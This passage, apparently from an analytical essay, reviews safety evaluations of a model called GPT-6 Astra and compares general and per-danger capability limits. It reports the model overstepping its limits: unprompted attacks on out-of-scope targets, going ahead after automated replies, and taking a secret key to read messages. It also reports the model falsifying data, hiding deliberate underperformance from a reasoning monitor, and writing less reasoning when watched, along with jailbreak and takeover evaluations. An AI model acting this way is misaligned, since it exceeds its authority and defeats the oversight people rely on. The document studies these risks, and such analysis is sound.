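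Irregular's results were less alarming because it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular's and OpenAI's results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular's tests had no internet access, while OpenAI's allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents. Together, they suggest that Astra's success against well-defended systems depends on the target and on how much support Astra has.

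The default version of Astra, which most customers use, gives attackers much less help. It completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is dangerous), compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

Astra's weights are the same with or without safeguards. Safeguards are part of the surroundings *E*, so adding them moves the upper edge and may well take it from below Astra to above it.

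A low success rate could still be too high if attackers can keep trying. If every request had an independent 2.4 percent chance of producing an exploit, 29 requests would give slightly better than even odds of at least one exploit. Real requests aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account. But an attacker can rephrase the request or open another account, so resistance to jailbreaks matters more than the average completion rate.

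Resistance to jailbreaks has improved. Without its outer filters, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

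Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. Astra exceeded the company's threshold on three of four tests related to helping novices, but it exceeded one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On that test, which has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent without counting refusals and 90 percent with them, against a threshold of 80 percent. OpenAI counts refusals because they may hide knowledge. This is a sensible precaution, but training a model to refuse more can then make it look more dangerous. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

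Astra did not exceed OpenAI's thresholds on any of the four tests for the Critical level, which concern help to experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused about 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

### An attack nobody asked for

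Safeguards against misuse are designed to detect harmful requests, so they help less when the request is harmless and the model oversteps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of such overstepping on 28 September. The test simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber filters were off. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

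The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In the institute's results, which OpenAI published in its system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra therefore seems to follow a clear prohibition nearly always, but without one it often acts as if it had permission. OpenAI similarly attributes Astra's misbehaviour in programming tasks to eagerness to finish and an overly permissive reading of instructions.

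Astra's reasoning suggests that it hadn't simply overlooked the limits of the exercise. In a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, it always considered what was in scope. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated. In these simulations, Astra didn't always wait "for your input on consequential decisions", although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says it does.

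If the figures count completed attacks, some of the gap between the two models may come from a difference in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol could have tried as often but failed more. A count of attempts would measure propensity better.

A simulation also can't show how often Astra would do this to real companies. Other AI models generated everything Astra saw, and it often considered that the setting might be fake, sometimes after spotting actual inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the setting is fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test. But models can get this wrong, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. The simulation also can't show whether a real attack would succeed, since the targeted software's maintainers might notice it.

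OpenAI reports that, in the institute's cyber tests with live internet access, two of 19 unauthorised events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. So an OpenAI model has overstepped outside a simulation, but these events don't show how often Astra oversteps.

### Fewer errors per task

Astra looks safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In one, the company added a tempting but forbidden target to extremely hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and provides little evidence about other tasks. The institute's simulations had different targets, so Astra could do better on one test and worse on the other.

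OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

For Astra, that is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. A company that gave it a million similar tasks a year could expect around 630 serious flags. Astra would produce more of them in total than GPT-5.6 Sol if people gave it more than about twice as much work. A flag isn't a confirmed loss, and OpenAI's staff may give riskier or safer tasks than most customers do.

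Whether Astra is dangerous in the accident sense therefore depends on the task. It is probably within the limit for tasks that people can check and undo. Giving it broad access to payments or live systems is harder to defend, because one bad action in 1,600 could do lasting damage there. OpenAI monitors Astra for such actions and can stop it, but the monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some API requests, OpenAI can't stop the conversation automatically.

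There is less evidence about autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI's capability tests for Astra cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but not whether it can earn money, rent servers and keep copies of itself running. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. Much weaker models could already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, so Astra probably could too if it had access to its own weights. Nobody has published evidence that it could survive people trying to shut it down.

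### Takeover and a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI judged Astra to be below its High level for self-improvement. The model was good at finding bugs and at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI says that speedup doesn't show that it could design and run training at the frontier. The system card names outside evaluators for cyber, biology and alignment, but none for self-improvement, as in the report on GPT-5.5. If OpenAI is right, Astra may also fall below Carlsmith's sweet spot, despite its mathematics scores, because it can't yet do enough of the research he wants AI systems to do.

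The evidence on loss of control is mixed. The UK institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of its runs that it might be in a test.

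Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has much better control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers read this text partly to catch bad intentions. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write there 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to think about something other than the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

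Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute estimates that, under this condition, Astra succeeds half of the time on competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure is 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra may be able to do badly on tests on purpose without being caught, which weakens the evidence that it is below the other limits. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to. Astra's low scores on the tests for self-improvement and for Critical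 biology are therefore reassuring only if it was trying to do well.

There is no evidence that it wasn't. Astra hid its mistakes in that test only when told to, and OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts in several tests. But in another test, Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, when it was told that a monitor was reading it.

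OpenAI is fairly confident that architecture changes did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. An outside commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts most of OpenAI's main safety claims but doubts its explanation for the loss of monitorability. The cause matters because a design that reduces written reasoning could make the problem worse with each new model. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

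None of these tests measured whether Astra could take control from humanity. The UK institute ran out of time to test whether Astra can evade monitors during long tasks. OpenAI noticed internally that Astra's agents readily communicate with other agents working for the same user, but its measurements leave this out. Taking over would probably require far more than Astra has demonstrated, but the evidence for that is mostly that tests haven't found such abilities.

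### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problem was the model's propensity to overstep, and filters for harmful requests do little to prevent that.

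A high level of cyber capability doesn't explain the decision, since OpenAI released Astra and later GPT-6.1 Terra at the Critical level. Yet Astra had also acted outside its authorised scope in the UK institute's simulations. OpenAI's case for releasing it relied partly on tests in which it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can meet that relative standard and still exceed a fixed limit on risk.

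The verdicts below use the severity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, except for accidents, where smaller losses also count. They are judgements rather than calculations because there is no published risk tolerance.

| Notion | Main evidence | Verdict on Astra | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, cyber | New attacks on a hardened browser and operating system; 2.4 percent of exploit tasks completed by default | Above the edge without safeguards, below it with them | Few attackers get past the safeguards, and nobody steals the weights |
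| Misuse, biology and chemistry | Above OpenAI's threshold on three of four novice tests and none of four expert tests | Treated as above the edge for novices without safeguards; below it for experts | Test scores reflect the help a person would get in a laboratory |
| Accident | About one serious flag per 1,600 replayed tasks; unrequested attacks in simulations | Below the edge for reversible work; doubtful for broad access to live systems | Behaviour in simulations resembles behaviour in real use |
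| Autonomous action | Strong hacking skills; no published test of sustained replication | Probably past the Beijing red line; unknown for full ARA | Skill at hacking carries over to copying itself |
| Takeover | Below High for self-improvement; harder to monitor | Probably below the edge | Astra did not deliberately underperform, and countermeasures work |

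## One general limit or a separate limit for each danger

OpenAI judged Astra separately for each danger it tracks, and released the model once it trusted the safeguards. A general limit would instead stop a model at a certain overall level of ability, even if nobody can name the harm it would do. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a general limit for the whole industry, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that combines the two kinds of limit.

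### How separate limits combine

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks set a separate threshold for each danger, and Google DeepMind's framework has its own "critical capability levels". Under this design, a developer may go ahead with a model only if, for every listed danger, the model is below the threshold or has good enough safeguards.

Suppose that, without safeguards, models become unacceptable for cyber above capability step 5, for biology above step 7 and for self-improvement above step 9. The developer has to stop at step 5. If it builds filters that keep the cyber risk acceptable up to step 10, it can go on to step 7, where biology stops it, and better cyber filters gain it nothing more. The upper edge of the whole range is the smallest of the separate edges:

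*U* = min(*U*<sub>cyber</sub>, *U*<sub>biology</sub>, *U*<sub>self-improvement</sub>).

This works only if the developer stops when it reaches the limit. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a pause if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards. The 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Crossing a threshold can therefore show that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate without obliging the company to stop.

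### OpenAI's proposal for a general limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. Later training and clever prompting mainly draw out what is already there. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

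log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*).

- A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.
- A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw appear as its scores fell. The perplexities in the second column are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

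| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

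He proposes "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Exame points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

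Eight days later, in a post for OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave a broader reason for limiting general capability. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. They want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold in a series. They think perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for these thresholds.

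The first threshold would focus on monitorability, which is how reliably people or other AI systems can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. Developers would stop at a set perplexity and could continue only once monitorability was high enough. For example, they might have to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until monitors catch 99 percent of planted sabotage, even when the model is trying to hide it (the figures are invented). Astra would fail such a test if the monitor could read only its reasoning, because it hid most of its deliberate mistakes from such a monitor.

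Altman and Brockman don't explain how a perplexity score could be used to measure how far a system exceeds people. A score of 0.70 measures how well a model predicts a certain text, and no comparable score exists for human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Infocom notes that the post also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

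### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He suggested checkpoints at which a model would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. His November essay proposes five principles for a law that would cover only frontier companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

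- Companies would assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed testers would check for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
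- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The tests for biology and cybersecurity amount to separate limits. The power to block a model whose capability has grown faster than its safety is closer to a general limit, because a regulator could use it without proving that a particular disaster was likely. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he gives no values and would let a qualified agency choose them.

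The wait applies whatever the danger, but it limits how fast capability grows rather than how far. It would therefore give developers more time in the useful-but-safe range without changing the range's upper limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying. He supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the capability level that worries him. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The gain would be smaller if companies used the wait to prepare the next training run with older models.

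Common Dreams reports similar criticism from Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI. He thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, since the only bill its lobbyists have promoted is the October draft. That draft includes a requirement of imminent harm, whereas under the essay's last principle, inadequate safeguards would be enough to block a model.

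### The proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which isn't the same as AI that surpasses people intellectually. A system confined to proving theorems might far exceed every mathematician and still be easy to switch off. In the July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, hundreds of agents escaped control without surpassing people at everything. A ban on loss of control would need much the same evidence as Carlsmith's takeover limit. A ban on superhuman intellect looks easier to apply, but lawmakers would have to decide which abilities count, because AI's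 abilities are so uneven.

The ban and OpenAI's proposal differ most over a system that is superhuman and demonstrably safe. Altman and Brockman would let the limit rise as confidence in safety grows, while Casar and Sanders would keep the ban. Keeping the ban makes sense if no evidence of safety could ever be good enough, or if people shouldn't share the world with superhuman systems even when the systems are safe.

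### Dangers that nobody has listed

The best argument for a general limit is that people have been bad at predicting what AI will be able to do. Researchers can often estimate a model's score on a known test from how well it predicts text, but this method doesn't identify abilities that nobody has written a test for. Yudkowsky said about OpenAI's data that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. In early December, after the sudden official warnings about encryption, Zvi wrote that anyone who assumes AI will do only a fixed list of things is "reasoning from a bad premise". The facts of that episode were still unclear, and a framework with a cyber threshold might well have covered it, so it is better evidence that AI abilities surprise people than that the list of dangers is incomplete.

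The lists of dangers have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both demoted autonomous replication, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework. Separate limits don't cover a danger until someone adds that danger to the list. A general limit could stop the model before then, if the new danger comes with greater general ability.

A general limit based on perplexity may also be harder for a model to get around, because a developer calculates perplexity directly from the model's predictions, usually before training it to act as an assistant. A finished model that is tested with questions about viruses has more opportunity to answer badly on purpose.

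Common Dreams describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think judging models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators can't reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection applies to Amodei's plan, to company frameworks, and to part of OpenAI's proposal, under which somebody would still have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough to pass the next threshold.

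A general limit also needs a reason for its level. If nobody can say what a model at 0.69 might do, it is hard to explain why 0.70 is acceptable and 0.69 is not. One answer, based on OpenAI's emphasis on monitorability, is to set the limit where people can no longer detect bad behaviour, whatever it might be. This is a sensible reason to stop a system that might act against its users, but a weaker one for misuse, because a fully monitorable model may still do exactly what a terrorist asks.

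### What perplexity misses

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a finished system capable. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, the most serious being that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds this pattern in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them must therefore have come after pretraining, and a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

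Pretraining has since started to improve again, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz also says the graph may be distorted, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, the scores may not correct for this, and the sample of text is small.

Differences in tokens are a bigger problem when comparing companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with −ln(*p*) adding up to 1,000 for each. One company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.80. The other splits it into 1,600 tokens and gets 0.625. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop, although neither model is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive rule would make Anthropic's models look closer to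 the limit.

Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens would fix the example, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check the figures. If the companies agreed on a public text instead, a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

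Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but less than a third if it is 0.50. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence, so equal reductions in perplexity could become more dangerous as models improve.

Developers might also game the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could make its model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Both think a limit on pretraining alone wouldn't be enough.

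Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power, so that companies also make less progress on methods for building stronger models. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of computing power. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can also build a stronger model within the same limit. Perplexity would reflect at least the part of that gain that comes from pretraining.

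Even a perfect measure of general ability would not reflect a model's surroundings, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would score the same despite their different safeguards. Specialised systems could also fall well below a limit based on that measure, because a model that designs virus genomes may be very bad at predicting computer code.

### What separate limits keep, and what they assume

Separate limits allow more useful work when an AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose a regulator either caps the cyber and biology scores at 70 each or caps the average of three scores at 55. The scores below are invented.

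| Model | Engineering | Cyber | Biology | Average | Separate limits | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering specialist | 95 | 45 | 40 | 60 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Biology specialist | 40 | 20 | 90 | 50 | Stopped | Allowed |
| All-rounder | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | Stopped | Stopped |

The general limit blocks the harmless specialist engineering model but allows the specialist biology model, which could help to design a virus. A regulator could stop the biology model by lowering the limit to 45, but that would rule out even more engineering work.

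Most leading models are closer to the all-rounder, so separate limits have less of an advantage for them. Better planning, for example, helps with almost everything. Safeguards can still partly separate the uses, but only while nobody steals the weights or gets around the filters.

Separate limits also rely on several tests at once. If a model is past four limits and each test has a 5 percent chance of missing this, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one danger gets no safeguards, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that hides its abilities on one test may hide them on the others too. For a given average error rate, this correlation makes at least one miss less likely, but it raises the chance that all four tests fail together.

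Despite these weaknesses, developers could use both designs. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them. Developers could treat a general measure as a signal to stop and look for new dangers, then use the separate limits to decide which uses are safe. A false alarm would delay a useful model by some weeks of testing rather than block it. If testers can't find the new danger, this compromise fails, and only a general limit that stops development would help.

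### Evidence that would favour each design

Developers could start by measuring perplexity per character on the same unseen text, then testing their finished models for each known danger. If models with the same perplexity were about equally good at hacking, biology and AI research, a general limit would work nearly as well as separate ones. If their abilities differed widely, as those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 apparently do, separate limits would be better. Mowshowitz thinks comparing models within one company would be useful even before anyone works out how to compare them across companies. He also criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity.

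Pachocki's forecast provides another test. Before a model reaches 0.70, developers could publish the full list of abilities they test for. Independent researchers could later count the important new abilities missing from it. Several omissions would be strong evidence for basing the decision to stop on general capability, while a complete list would suggest that separate limits were enough, at least for that step.

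A developer could test whether dangerous abilities can be kept apart from useful ones by removing knowledge of viruses from a strong research model and paying an outside team to restore it. Separate limits for each danger would look much more workable if the restoration took years and millions of dollars than if one engineer could do it in a weekend.

The case for combining perplexity with monitorability depends on how closely the two are related. If monitors catch less sabotage as perplexity falls, whichever company built the model, then perplexity is a reasonable warning of where oversight will fail. But if monitorability depends mostly on how a developer designs and trains its models, regulators would do better to set a minimum for monitorability itself, and a developer could keep lowering perplexity as long as its models met that minimum.
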